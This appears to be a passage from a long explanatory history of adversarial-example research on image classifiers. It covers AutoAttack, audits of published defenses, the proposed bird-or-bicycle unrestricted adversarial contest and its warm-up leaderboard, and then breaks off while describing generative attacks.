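If a network's logits are 5 for the correct label, 3 for the next and 1 for the last, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so large logits do not mask the gradient as they can with cross-entropy. For the runs aimed at a particular wrong label, Croce and Hein put that label's logit in the numerator and adjusted the denominator.

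One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.16% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

The other two attacks, Square Attack and FAB, are included for networks on which both versions of Auto-PGD do badly. On a different CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the better of the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced it only to 32.34%. FAB did not fool that network on any additional images. Together the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

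Croce and Hein still had to choose settings such as the three-quarters rule, but they used the same ones for every network, dataset and distance measure. Someone testing a new defense only has to supply the model and the radius.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 networks from recent papers. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The developers of the remaining network had attacked it with 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

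### Claimed and surviving accuracy

The next table compares the four openly attacked networks. For the MIT networks, the first strong attack is the best of the organizers' own entries when they opened the white-box boards. For the TRADES networks, it is the 1,000-step PGD run. The best known attack is the lowest figure from the boards and the attack papers discussed so far. The difference is the gap between the first strong attack and the best known attack.

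| Network | First strong attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, MNIST, radius 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.5% | 88.00% | 1.62 |
| MIT, CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.0% | 44.00% | 3.04 |
| TRADES, MNIST, radius 0.3 | 95.60% | 92.8% | 92.46% | 3.14 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, radius 0.031 | 56.43% | 53.1% | 52.92% | 3.51 |

The first three columns of figures depend on how hard the networks were attacked as well as on the networks themselves. If Madry and colleagues had started their MNIST leaderboard with a single run of PGD without restarts, the difference in the first row would be 4.52 points instead of 1.62.

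AutoAttack came within half a point of the best result in every row, without being adjusted for any of the four. By the spring of 2020, one automatic run could therefore have found most of what outsiders found over several years.

The TRADES network's lead over the MIT network on CIFAR-10 shrank only from 9.4 points to 8.9. The lead on MNIST is harder to attribute to the TRADES loss, because the TRADES network was also larger, with four convolutional layers instead of two. When Zhang and colleagues trained the larger network by the MIT method, its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 96.01%, compared with 96.07% with TRADES.

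Croce and Hein report that by 2020 another group had trained an MNIST network with a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at radius 0.3. That is higher than the accuracy that either the TRADES network or the other MNIST challenge network kept under attack.

### Two audits of other defenses

Most researchers who proposed a defense in these years did not open a public leaderboard. Two groups of attackers tested a selection of these defenses and found much larger gaps between claimed and true accuracy.

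Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defense's design. For defenses with steps that have no useful derivative, the team ran those steps normally but replaced them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defenses that changed the image or the network at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, each within the limits that its own paper had set.

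One of the two survivors was the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network. The other, by Na and co-workers, also used adversarial training and had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the usual radius.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented all thirteen newer defenses they tested. By then nearly all the defenders had tried adaptive attacks, but these were often copied from attacks that had worked on other defenses. The attackers contacted the defenders before publishing, and those behind twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results.

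The table gives some of the claims from both audits. All are for CIFAR-10 except the one for random resizing, which used full-size photographs.

| Defense | How it works | Claimed | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training (2018) | Turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (2018) | Moves the picture toward typical images before classifying it | 46% | 9% |
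| Random resizing and padding (2018) | Changes the picture's size and border at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training (2020) | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity (2020) | Combines several networks trained to differ | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training (2020) | Averages the answers on blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |

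Standard tools broke the ensemble. Its developers had run PGD for only 10 steps, each a tenth of the radius, so an attack could barely cross the ball. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A newer attack fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

AutoAttack would have missed some of these failures. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been tried on four of the thirteen defenses they studied and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. The network on which AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy appears to use the k-winners-take-all defense, which their own attack reduced to 0.16%. Their attack estimated the gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image, a method suited to a network whose output jumps at every small change. AutoAttack also cannot be applied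 directly to defenses that detect and reject altered images.

### Did open invitations make the claims accurate?

The four networks with public boards lost between 1.6 and 3.5 points of their claimed accuracy, while many audited defenses lost nearly all of theirs. Inviting attacks may keep defenders honest, but the evidence does not distinguish that explanation from two others.

Defenders choose whether to invite attacks, and those who have already attacked their own model hard have less to fear from a public leaderboard. The MIT group had published its white-box accuracies before outsiders had the weights, so outside attacks cannot explain why those figures were nearly right. The prospect of being attacked may have made the group more careful, but the record contains no test of this.

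All four networks also used adversarial training, so any advantage that seems to come from the public boards could equally come from that method. Croce and Hein's results allow a rough check, because they include 26 other CIFAR-10 networks whose makers apparently ran no such board. Sixteen of them lost less than 6 points, with a median loss of 2.9, and the other ten lost more than 11. The MIT and TRADES networks, which had boards, lost 3.0 and 3.4 points. Their claims were therefore about as accurate as those for the sixteen, most of which were trained with variants of adversarial training.

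Defenders who used adversarial training could also make inaccurate claims. Three of the failed defenses in the table above combined it with another idea. Tramèr and colleagues found that such combinations were often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the extra component weakened the attack used in training.

Publishing code did not ensure that a defense's robustness claims were correct. Four of the nine ICLR 2018 papers came with complete source code, and Athalye and colleagues broke three of those four. In 2020 the attackers could get the code for all thirteen defenses, which made the audits easier but had not led anyone to correct the claims beforehand.

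Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, not a random sample, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail. Plain adversarial training was not among the thirteen, and Mądry was one of the four attackers.

On both TRADES boards, the first outside entry found most of the errors that anyone ever added, 72% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. A public board would therefore probably have exposed a claim as inflated as the diversity ensemble's at the first serious entry, if a skilled attacker had taken an interest. No such failure occurred on any of the four boards, so this remains a prediction.

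The remaining errors of about three points also matter, because many new defenses claim improvements of that size. In Croce and Hein's tests, three CIFAR-10 networks, by Rice et al., Hendrycks et al. and Alayrac et al., had reported accuracies of 58%, 57.4% and 56.3%. AutoAttack reduced these to 53.4%, 54.9% and 56.0%, reversing their order.

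## September 2018: a contest proposal open to any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle

The MIT and TRADES leaderboards accepted only pictures within a stated distance of the original, and several groups had fooled the MIT networks with rotations, shifts and small edits outside that limit. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no such limit. Attackers could submit any picture that people agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and they won if the classifier confidently mislabeled it.

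Five researchers at Google Brain (Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow) and Paul Christiano at OpenAI published draft rules and asked for comments. They ran a warm-up round with fixed attacks, but there is no sign that they ever opened the full contest.

### Why the organizers dropped the ball

An altered picture inside the ball keeps the label of the original, so a program can score thousands of attacks without a person labeling any of them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). The drawback is that only pictures very close to a labeled one can count as attacks.

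Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, asked which real attackers would accept such a limit. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- **A change nobody can notice**, made to a picture the attacker did not choose.
- **Any change that preserves the content.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- **Any input that looks genuine to a person**, such as a disguised face that passes a security guard.
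- **Any input with the required content.** A spammer can write any email that delivers the advertisement.
- **Any input at all**, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real product whose attackers needed an unnoticeable change. The usual example in papers was a stop sign altered subtly to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over instead. The bird-or-bicycle contest is closer to spam, where the attacker has to get a message across but can choose the wording. In the contest, the attacker needs a picture of a bird or a bicycle but can choose any clear one.

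Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MIT group's MNIST network without the limit of 0.3. They changed only the background, leaving a two-pixel margin around each digit, and reduced accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause a misclassification.

An attacker who can choose the starting picture may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. The MIT network mislabels about 120 of the 10,000 unaltered test digits, so this attack would quickly succeed against it.

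Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had already used the contest's term, "unrestricted adversarial examples", for attacks without a norm limit. They generated pictures from scratch instead of altering existing ones.

Brown and colleagues were also motivated by safety in general. They wanted systems that never make confident mistakes, whether or not anyone is attacking them. A home assistant that is wrongly confident about whom its owner wants to text, for example, may send a private message to the wrong person instead of asking. Models that resisted small pixel changes were still vulnerable to small rotations, so Brown and colleagues saw no reason to expect that a model hardened against one kind of attack would withstand the next.

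### How much of image space do the balls cover?

Brown and colleagues backed their case with an estimate. They considered pictures of 229 by 229 pixels, or 52,441 pixels in all, with 256 possible values for each pixel. At a radius of 16, they allowed each pixel 32 values inside the ball. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had 40,152 test pictures in its 2014 competition, so the balls around all of them cover at most this share of all possible pictures:

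40152 × 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ / 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ = 40152 × (1/8)⁵²⁴⁴¹

The proposal gives the share of the space that the balls cover as about 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴, but its formula comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Each factor of 1/8 lowers the power of ten by 0.903, so 52,441 of them lower it by 47,359, and the 40,152 pictures raise it by only 4.6. The formula also leaves out the fact that a radius of 16 allows 33 values (16 up, 16 down and no change) and that a color picture has three numbers per pixel. Correcting for both gives about 10⁻¹³⁹⁹⁷⁰. By any of these figures, the balls cover a vanishingly small part of the space.

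That is a weak argument for the contest, however, because nearly all possible pictures are noise, which the contest excludes. The relevant figure is the share of clear bird and bicycle pictures that lie outside the balls, and nobody can calculate it. But a new photograph of a bird will almost certainly differ from every test picture by more than 16 at some pixel, so practically every picture given to a deployed classifier is outside the balls.

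### Birds, bicycles and three judges

Without label propagation, people have to label every attack, so the organizers needed a task on which people would rarely disagree. Existing models also had to be able to reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so that a failure under attack would not just mean the task was hard. Finally, the task had to be one that hand-written rules could not solve. If it had been as simple as reversing a string of letters, the organizers would have had to require machine learning, and they expected the best entries to fall near the boundary of whatever definition of machine learning they chose.

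Telling birds from bicycles met these conditions. The organizers took photographs from Open Images, a public collection, and had several people label each one. They kept a photograph only if every labeler agreed that it obviously showed a bird or obviously showed a bicycle.

The judges were to examine attackers' pictures in the same way, with at least three judges for each picture. They answered these questions:

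1. Does the photo contain a bird, or a depiction of one such as a toy or a painting, anywhere in the image?
2. Does it contain a bicycle, or a depiction of one?
3. If one of the two is definitely absent and the other may be present, which pixels belong to the largest bird or bicycle?
4. Is that object complete within the frame, with nothing in front of it, and real rather than a depiction?

Judges chose between "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two less certain answers when asked whether each object was present. Answering "definitely" also meant the judge was confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. A picture passed only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other, the object took up at least half the image, and it met every condition in the last question.

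The wording about depictions rules out pasting a small picture of a bird into the corner of a bicycle photo to make the model answer "bird". The judges would have to report both a bird and a bicycle, so the picture would fail. A photograph of a toy bird also fails, because the main object has to be real. Photorealistic computer renderings count as real, so attackers can easily produce birds in any pose.

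The condition about obstruction applies only to the object, so an attacker could fill the background with strange patterns, much as Gilmer and colleagues did with MNIST, provided the judges still saw one clear bird. The amount of background available is uncertain because the instructions do not specify how to measure "half of the image". A bicycle is mostly gaps, so it might fill the frame and still cover far less than half of the pixels.

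Brown and Olsson (2018) wrote in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", and listed photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models. The judging rules are narrower and exclude paintings and cropped or distant objects. Brown and Olsson gave a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise as examples of pictures they would discard.

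### What a defense had to do

A defense could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It made a confident mistake if it answered "bird" when all the judges said "bicycle", or the reverse, and a single confident mistake broke it. On the MIT group's MNIST board, by contrast, a network that misclassified 1,200 of 10,000 digits under attack was one of the most robust in the world.

Defenders could use any method for deciding when to abstain. To stop a defense from abstaining on everything, the organizers planned to test it on a private eligibility set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. They gave the requirement as 80% accuracy in one place and as perfect accuracy on 80% of the set in another. With 1,000 pictures, a defense that labeled 800 correctly and confidently mislabeled the other 200 would meet the first version. Under the second, it could abstain on 200 pictures but would have to label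 the rest correctly. Only the second version makes sense for a contest about avoiding confident mistakes.

A new defense also had to:

- withstand every adversarial example that attackers had submitted before;
- process at least one picture per minute on a single graphics processor;
- come as readable code in a common programming framework, which ruled out deliberately obscure designs.

A defense could pass the eligibility test and still make rare mistakes. If it mislabels one ordinary photograph in 10,000, a test on 1,000 photographs will reveal no mistakes about 90% of the time, but an attacker who tries 50,000 will find at least one more than 99% of the time. The eligibility set only measured coverage, and the organizers left the search for mistakes to the attackers.

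Attackers would receive the whole defense, including its training code, inference code and trained weights. The MIT group had at first kept its weights secret, but Brown and colleagues wanted models that make no confident mistakes, which is a stronger requirement than making mistakes hard to find.

### Stakes, prizes and appeals

The organizers planned to publish each eligible defense by the end of the week after its submission. Anyone could then attack it, at first only for recognition. Attackers could win money only after someone had staked the defense, which meant setting aside a small prize for whoever broke it first.

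Every few weeks, a review board of researchers who had helped organize the contest would choose defenses to stake. It would favor ones that were easy to run and had some chance of surviving, though it could make exceptions for a prominent defense from a major conference. A team could also stake its own defense by funding the attackers' prize. If nobody broke the defense, the team would get this money back along with its share of the defenders' prize.

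Half of the prize pool was for defenders and half for attackers. The first staked defense to go 90 days unbroken would win the defenders' half, or share it with any others from the same batch that had also survived. The organizers had not yet decided the size of the pool and were considering smaller prizes for defenses that lasted less than 90 days. People associated with the contest could enter on either side but could not win money.

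Each team could submit at most ten attacks a day, because people had to look at every picture. A team needed an email address linked to a published preprint, or special permission from the review board. Every Friday at midnight the organizers would collect the week's attacks, publish them all, and then send them to the judges.

Publishing attacks weekly would let defenders learn from them and let outsiders check that the pictures were clear. It also let both sides respond to each other, unlike the MIT boards, because a defender could study a successful attack, build a new defense and enter again.

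Defenders could appeal to the review board if they thought the judges had accepted an ambiguous picture. The board could ask more judges or decide the matter itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, since they could usually upload a similar picture instead.

### One attack, from upload to verdict

Suppose the review board stakes a defense on a Monday. A team downloads it and uses 3D software to render a heron from thousands of angles against different backgrounds. The defense labels most of the pictures "bird" and abstains on many others. It labels one picture "bicycle", in which the heron stands beside two round drain covers. The team uploads this picture on Wednesday, using one of its ten attempts for the day.

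After the Friday deadline, the organizers publish the picture and send it to three judges. All three answer "definitely yes" for a bird. Two answer "definitely no" for a bicycle, but the third thinks the drain covers might be wheels and chooses "I'm not sure, but my best guess is no". The picture does not count, although no judge thought it showed a bicycle, so the defense remains unbeaten that week.

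The team replaces the round covers with square ones, confirms that the defense still classifies the picture as a bicycle, and uploads the new version. This time the judges are unanimous. They mark the heron's pixels, which fill more than half of the picture, and confirm that the heron is complete and unobstructed. The heron counts as real because the rendering is photorealistic.

The defenders appeal the verdict, arguing that the heron's thin legs look like part of a bicycle frame. The review board asks more judges, who all see a bird, so the defense has failed less than two weeks into its 90 days. The attacking team collects the prize, or splits it if another team also broke the defense that week. To become eligible, every later defense must label the heron correctly or abstain on it.

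### Abstaining on everything unfamiliar

Brown and colleagues explicitly allowed a defense to abstain on every adversarial picture, and the 80% rule applied only to ordinary pictures. A defense could therefore win by recognizing typical photographs and abstaining on everything else.

A program that answers only when a picture nearly matches one of its training photographs will make few mistakes, but it will abstain on almost every new photograph and fail the eligibility test. A successful defense has to accept most new photographs while refusing any picture an attacker builds to look acceptable to it. Even with only small changes to images, Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten detectors that tried to make this kind of distinction.

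Later theory supports the form of the rule. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied classifiers that may abstain and that face arbitrary inputs. Some abstention is necessary, because a classifier trained on a single example cannot know the labels of others. But a classifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a useful guarantee must also limit abstention. They placed the limit on ordinary inputs only. If P is the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q is the distribution of test inputs, which can be anything, the aim is that with high probability

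(share of P rejected) + (share of Q mislabeled) ≤ ε

There is no fixed limit on the share of Q that the classifier can reject, since Q may consist entirely of strange inputs. The contest similarly let a classifier abstain on 20% of ordinary pictures and on any number of attackers' pictures, but allowed no confident mistakes on the attackers' pictures.

The two settings differ in whether the learner sees the test inputs before deciding which to reject. In Goldwasser and colleagues' method it does, though without their labels. Suppose that the inputs are numbers, that the positive ones form an unknown interval, and that every training example is negative. The interval could lie in any gap between the training examples. A learner who must decide in advance can rule out mistakes only by abstaining in every gap, and nearly all new ordinary numbers fall in a gap. A learner who sees the test numbers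 first can abstain only in gaps where many of them cluster, answer "negative" elsewhere, and make few mistakes.

A contest defense had to be complete before anyone attacked it, so it could not use this method. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even simple problems like the interval have no such guarantee without the unlabeled inputs. This suggests that a winner would have needed strong assumptions about what pictures look like. It does not prove the contest unwinnable, because photographs of birds and bicycles have much more regularity than an arbitrary interval.

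The abstention rule's main weakness is as a test of usefulness, because it measured coverage only on pictures like those in the eligibility set. A defense that abstained on every bird photographed at dusk could still win if the set had few such photographs. This may be acceptable for a home assistant, which can ask its owner to repeat a command, but a self-driving car that abstained whenever the light was unusual would be of little use. The contest would not have distinguished that car from one that could handle unusual light.

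### Learning the private pictures

A defender who knew the eligibility pictures could answer on those and abstain on everything else. Defenders could learn about the pictures by submitting many defenses and comparing the results. The draft sets no limit on submissions and does not say how much of the score the organizers would reveal. If they revealed only whether a defense passed, each submission would yield at most one bit of information, and probing would be very slow. An exact percentage would reveal more.

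Defenders might not have needed to probe. The organizers took their pictures from Open Images, which anyone can download. If the private set came from the same source, a defender could store every bird and bicycle photograph in the collection, label exact matches and abstain on everything else. This lookup table would pass the eligibility test, and no attacker could break it, because it would abstain if even one pixel changed.

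Brown and colleagues anticipated memorization in general and reserved the right to run additional tests, citing a 2015 news report that an AI competition had barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu. Readable code would expose a crude lookup table, and the review board could withhold prizes for cheating. A few dozen new photographs would also expose the table, since it would abstain on all of them.

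These safeguards depend on the board's judgment, however, because the draft does not specify which tests the board would run or what score would count as failure. A neural network trained on the whole public collection that classified only similar pictures would be harder to judge, because its code would look normal and it might do fairly well on new photographs. The board would have to decide how large a drop in its score on those photographs would count as cheating.

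### What unanimous judges leave out

The unanimity rule avoids the MNIST challenge's problem with digits that change their label inside the ball. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, people decide what the final picture shows, so a classifier can't lose a point for agreeing with clear human judgment.

The rule also rejects many valid attacks. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of being certain about a valid picture, three judges will all be certain 73% of the time and five judges 59% of the time. The draft requires at least three judges but sets no maximum, and adding more would favor the defense. Attackers could offset this by sending several versions of a picture, within the limit of ten a day.

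The proposal excludes pictures that people find difficult, such as a bird in fog, a bicycle half hidden by a parked car or a small figure in the distance, though a deployed system would have to deal with them. Brown and Olsson excluded them to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders. A defense that failed would clearly not be ready for harder conditions, but success would show only that it could handle large, complete, unobstructed objects.

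The contest also excluded images that show neither a bird nor a bicycle, so they could never break a defense. A model could label static or a photograph of a teapot "bird" with complete confidence and still win. Yet Brown and colleagues gave models' high confidence on blatant errors as a reason for the contest, and cited work on networks that confidently label unrecognizable images.

The organizers took precautions against careless or biased judging. They planned to publish every picture with each judge's anonymous ID and answers, and to explain publicly whenever the review board overruled the judges. Before awarding the defenders' prize, the board would check every picture the judges had rejected, in case any was a valid attack. The board was not independent, because its members were connected with the contest, but they could not win prizes and had to recuse themselves when they had ties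 to a team.

### Is 90 days long enough?

Surviving for 90 days would have been a severe test of a defense only if capable people had spent that time attacking it. The first outside entry on the MIT group's white-box MNIST board appeared 198 days after the board opened. The comparison is imperfect, because entrants there had to beat a strong existing attack, while a contest attacker needed only one successful picture and could win money for it. Still, an early prize might have gone to a defense that few people had examined.

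The speed limit increased this risk. At the slowest permitted rate of one picture per minute, a single graphics processor could test 129,600 pictures in 90 days. Checking 50,000 ordinary photographs would take 35 days, and running the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack's version of Square Attack makes for one image would take three and a half days. Attackers could rent more processors or use the published weights to build a faster approximation, but either would take money or effort, and the organizers described the prize for breaking a defense as small.

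## 2018 to 2020: the warm-up round and its few outside entries

Brown and colleagues planned the bird-or-bicycle contest in two stages. The first was a warm-up that began when they announced the contest on September 13, 2018. Outsiders could only submit defenses, which the organizers tested against a fixed set of known attacks. The second stage, in which attackers could submit any clear picture, would start once researchers had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. The organizers also wanted to use the warm-up to test their software before prize money depended on it.

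### Three attacks and a later test

The project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the attacks:

- 1,000 pictures altered inside an L-infinity ball by a method called SPSA;
- 1,000 rotated and shifted pictures, found by a grid search;
- 100 pictures altered by a small Euclidean distance, found by the Boundary attack.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) climbs the loss much as PGD does, but it needs only the model's output scores. It estimates the gradient by adding a small random change to the picture, then subtracting the same change, and comparing the two outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the estimate as

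g = (1/q) · Σ [ J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x − σuᵢ) ] / (2σ) · uᵢ

J is the quantity the attacker wants to change, such as the correct label's lead over the best wrong one. Each uᵢ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one per pixel, q is the number of lists, and σ is a small step size. In the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂, the score changes at a rate of −1 in the direction (+1, +1) and 5 in the direction (+1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its rate gives (−1, −1) and (5, −5), which average to (2, −3), the exact gradient. The estimate is rougher for a photograph, because it has far more pixels than the number of directions an attacker can try.

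The grid search is Engstrom and colleagues' exhaustive test of rotations and shifts.

The Boundary attack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from a picture the model already mislabels and moves it toward the original in small random steps, undoing any step that makes the model label it correctly. In a simplified run on the two-pixel classifier, the original is (0.6, 0.3), labeled A, and the attack starts at (0.2, 0.8), labeled B. Moving halfway to the original gives (0.4, 0.55), and halfway again gives (0.5, 0.425), both still labeled B. Moving halfway once more gives (0.55, 0.3625), which scores just above zero and is labeled A. The attack undoes that step and tries moving sideways along the boundary between the two labels.

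The organizers later added a column for "common corruptions", meaning ordinary image damage such as blur, noise and fog. This test is easier than the other three because it does not search for the damage that hurts each model most.

### Accuracy at 80% coverage

A warm-up model had to return two logits, one for each class, and could not choose its own way of abstaining. The board reported its "accuracy at 80% coverage", which usually means the share of correct answers after discarding the fifth of the pictures on which the model is least confident.

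Suppose a model mislabels 150 of 1,000 attacked pictures. If all 150 are among the 200 it is least sure of, it scores 100%. If 100 of them are among the other 800, it gets 700 of those 800 right and scores 87.5%.

The published scores do not quite fit this rule. Discarding a fifth of 100 Boundary pictures would leave 80 answers, so every score would be a multiple of 1.25%, but two models scored 4.0% and 8.0%. The organizers may instead have set a confidence cutoff at which a model answered 80% of the unaltered pictures, and applied it to the attacked ones. This would be closer to the contest's rules, which let a defense abstain on any number of attackers' pictures, and more lenient toward a model that became unsure on tampered pictures. The project page gives only the phrase, without a formula.

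### The organizers' sham defense

Brown and colleagues expected many entries to beat these particular attacks and no others. To demonstrate this, they wrote such an entry in three lines of code. It adds random noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel, runs an ordinary network, and replaces the larger of the two outputs with 1 and the other with 0.

The rounding makes SPSA ineffective. The two slightly different copies of a picture that SPSA compares nearly always get the same rounded output, so the estimated gradient is 0. When the noise does change one of the outputs, the estimate points in a random direction.

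The noise defeats the Boundary attack, which steers toward borderline pictures. The classifier gives one such picture, the two-pixel (0.52, 0.38), a score of −0.10 and the wrong answer, B. With noise of this size added, it gives the right answer about 29% of the time. An attacker who sees the answer change therefore can't tell whether the last step or the noise caused it.

Neither trick removes any adversarial examples. An attacker with the code could skip the rounding and average over many noisy copies, much as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 to defeat a detector that relied on randomness. The sham defense also does nothing against rotations and shifts, because the grid search tries them all without following a gradient or a decision boundary.

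### The board

Google Brain supplied two baselines for a small version of the task with two kinds of MNIST digit: an undefended network and one trained by the MIT group's method. Both scored 100% on unaltered digits and 0% under the grid search and the Boundary attack. Under SPSA, the project page gives 19.6% for the MIT-style network and 0% for the undefended one, but an earlier copy of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* reverses these figures. The project page's version is more plausible, because the MIT method trains a network against small pixel changes of the kind SPSA makes. Even 19.6% is well below the roughly 50% that random guessing would score on a two-way task, so the attack was still changing most answers.

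The main board, for birds and bicycles, looked like this:

| Defense | Submitted by | Date | Unaltered | Corruptions | Grid | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Google Brain | Sep 29, 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | Google Brain | Oct 1, 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | Jan 17, 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
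| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | Dec 14, 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The two undefended baselines differ most on the grid search. Training on ImageNet made the first network far better at handling tilted and shifted objects but gave it no protection against SPSA. The second network's SPSA score was 12.8% in the earlier copy of the page, dated September 13. The organizers must have changed the network or the attack before October, but the board does not record which.

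Zhang, of Carnegie Mellon University, had led the work on the TRADES loss. His entry with Li, of Lehigh University, scored 99.5% on the grid search, 95% on the Boundary attack and 100% in the other columns. It is listed as not open source. Eleven months later, Qin and Uesato, of DeepMind, reached 100% in every column.

Uesato's entry came from outside the organizing team, but he had ties to the project. He had commented on drafts of the contest proposal, and the organizers had taken their SPSA attack from a paper he led. Alphabet also owned both DeepMind and Google Brain.

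The project page shows only the "top few distinct models" and refers readers to a longer scoreboard, so there were at least two outside entries and possibly more. The name TRADESv2 suggests an earlier version by the same team.

### Penalizing a crooked loss

LLR stands for local linearity regularizer, a training method that Qin, Martens and colleagues presented in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). The paper reports experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and does not cover the bird-or-bicycle entry. The entry's name suggests that Qin and Uesato combined LLR with ordinary adversarial training.

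Adversarial training is slow, and using a weaker attack to save time can produce a network that isn't robust. Qin and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD per update. Under a strong attack, the first two had 0.0% accuracy and the other three had about 46%. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned a jagged loss surface on which short attacks fail to find adversarial examples, a form of gradient masking.

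To measure how jagged the surface is, they compared the true loss at an altered picture with a straight-line forecast made from the original:

g(δ) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient at the original image and δ is an allowed change. The local linearity measure, γ, is the largest value of g in the ball. It was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

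For the two-pixel classifier, the loss at (0.6, 0.3) is 0.55, and the loss predicted from the gradient at the worst point in the ball, (0.5, 0.4), is 0.77. The true loss there is 0.80, so the prediction is off by 0.03. Multiplying the score by 100, which masks the gradient, lowers the prediction to practically 0 but raises the true loss at the worst point to 20. The prediction is then off by 20, so γ detects the masking that stops PGD.

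The measure also limits how much damage an attack can do. For every allowed δ,

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇L(x) | + γ

The right side covers the change that the gradient forecasts plus the largest possible error in the forecast. If both are small and the loss on the original picture is low, the loss stays low throughout the ball. Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks to minimize

L(x) + λγ + μ | δ* · ∇L(x) |

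where δ* is the change for which the forecast is worst, and λ and μ are weights that the trainer sets. A program still has to search for δ*, so each update still includes a small attack. The search finds only an approximate maximum, and the published accuracies are therefore measurements, as they were for the MIT and TRADES networks.

The main gain was speed. On ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a radius of 4, the method needed 2 search steps per update where adversarial training used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU cores. Accuracy under a white-box attack was also higher, 47.0% against 39.7%, on 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8, the method kept 52.81% accuracy under a MultiTargeted attack, compared with 50.53% for the team's own TRADES network of the same size and 49.79% for adversarial training. At radius 16 on ImageNet, it kept only 6.1%,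 no better than the alternatives.

The perfect score on birds and bicycles and the 47% on ImageNet came from different tasks and different attacks. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among a thousand, and warm-up models could leave their least certain answers out of the score. The warm-up's SPSA and Boundary attacks use only a model's outputs, while the ImageNet test used the network's true gradients. The warm-up leaderboard has no column for a white-box attack on pixels, although the planned contest would have given attackers the weights.

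Even against the same attacks, making no mistakes on 100 images is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and making none on 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. These are loose bounds for a contest that allowed no confident mistakes.

### Pictures made from scratch

Attackers in the contest could also have used kinds of pictures that the warm-up never tried. Song and colleagues made such pictures with a generator and a discriminator, the same two types of network as AdvGAN. Their generator starts from random numbers and a label instead of an existing picture, so an attacker can ask for a 3 and get a new picture of one.

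The attack leaves the generator alone and adjusts the random numbers. It looks for numbers that meet three aims at once:

- The classifier under attack gives the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.
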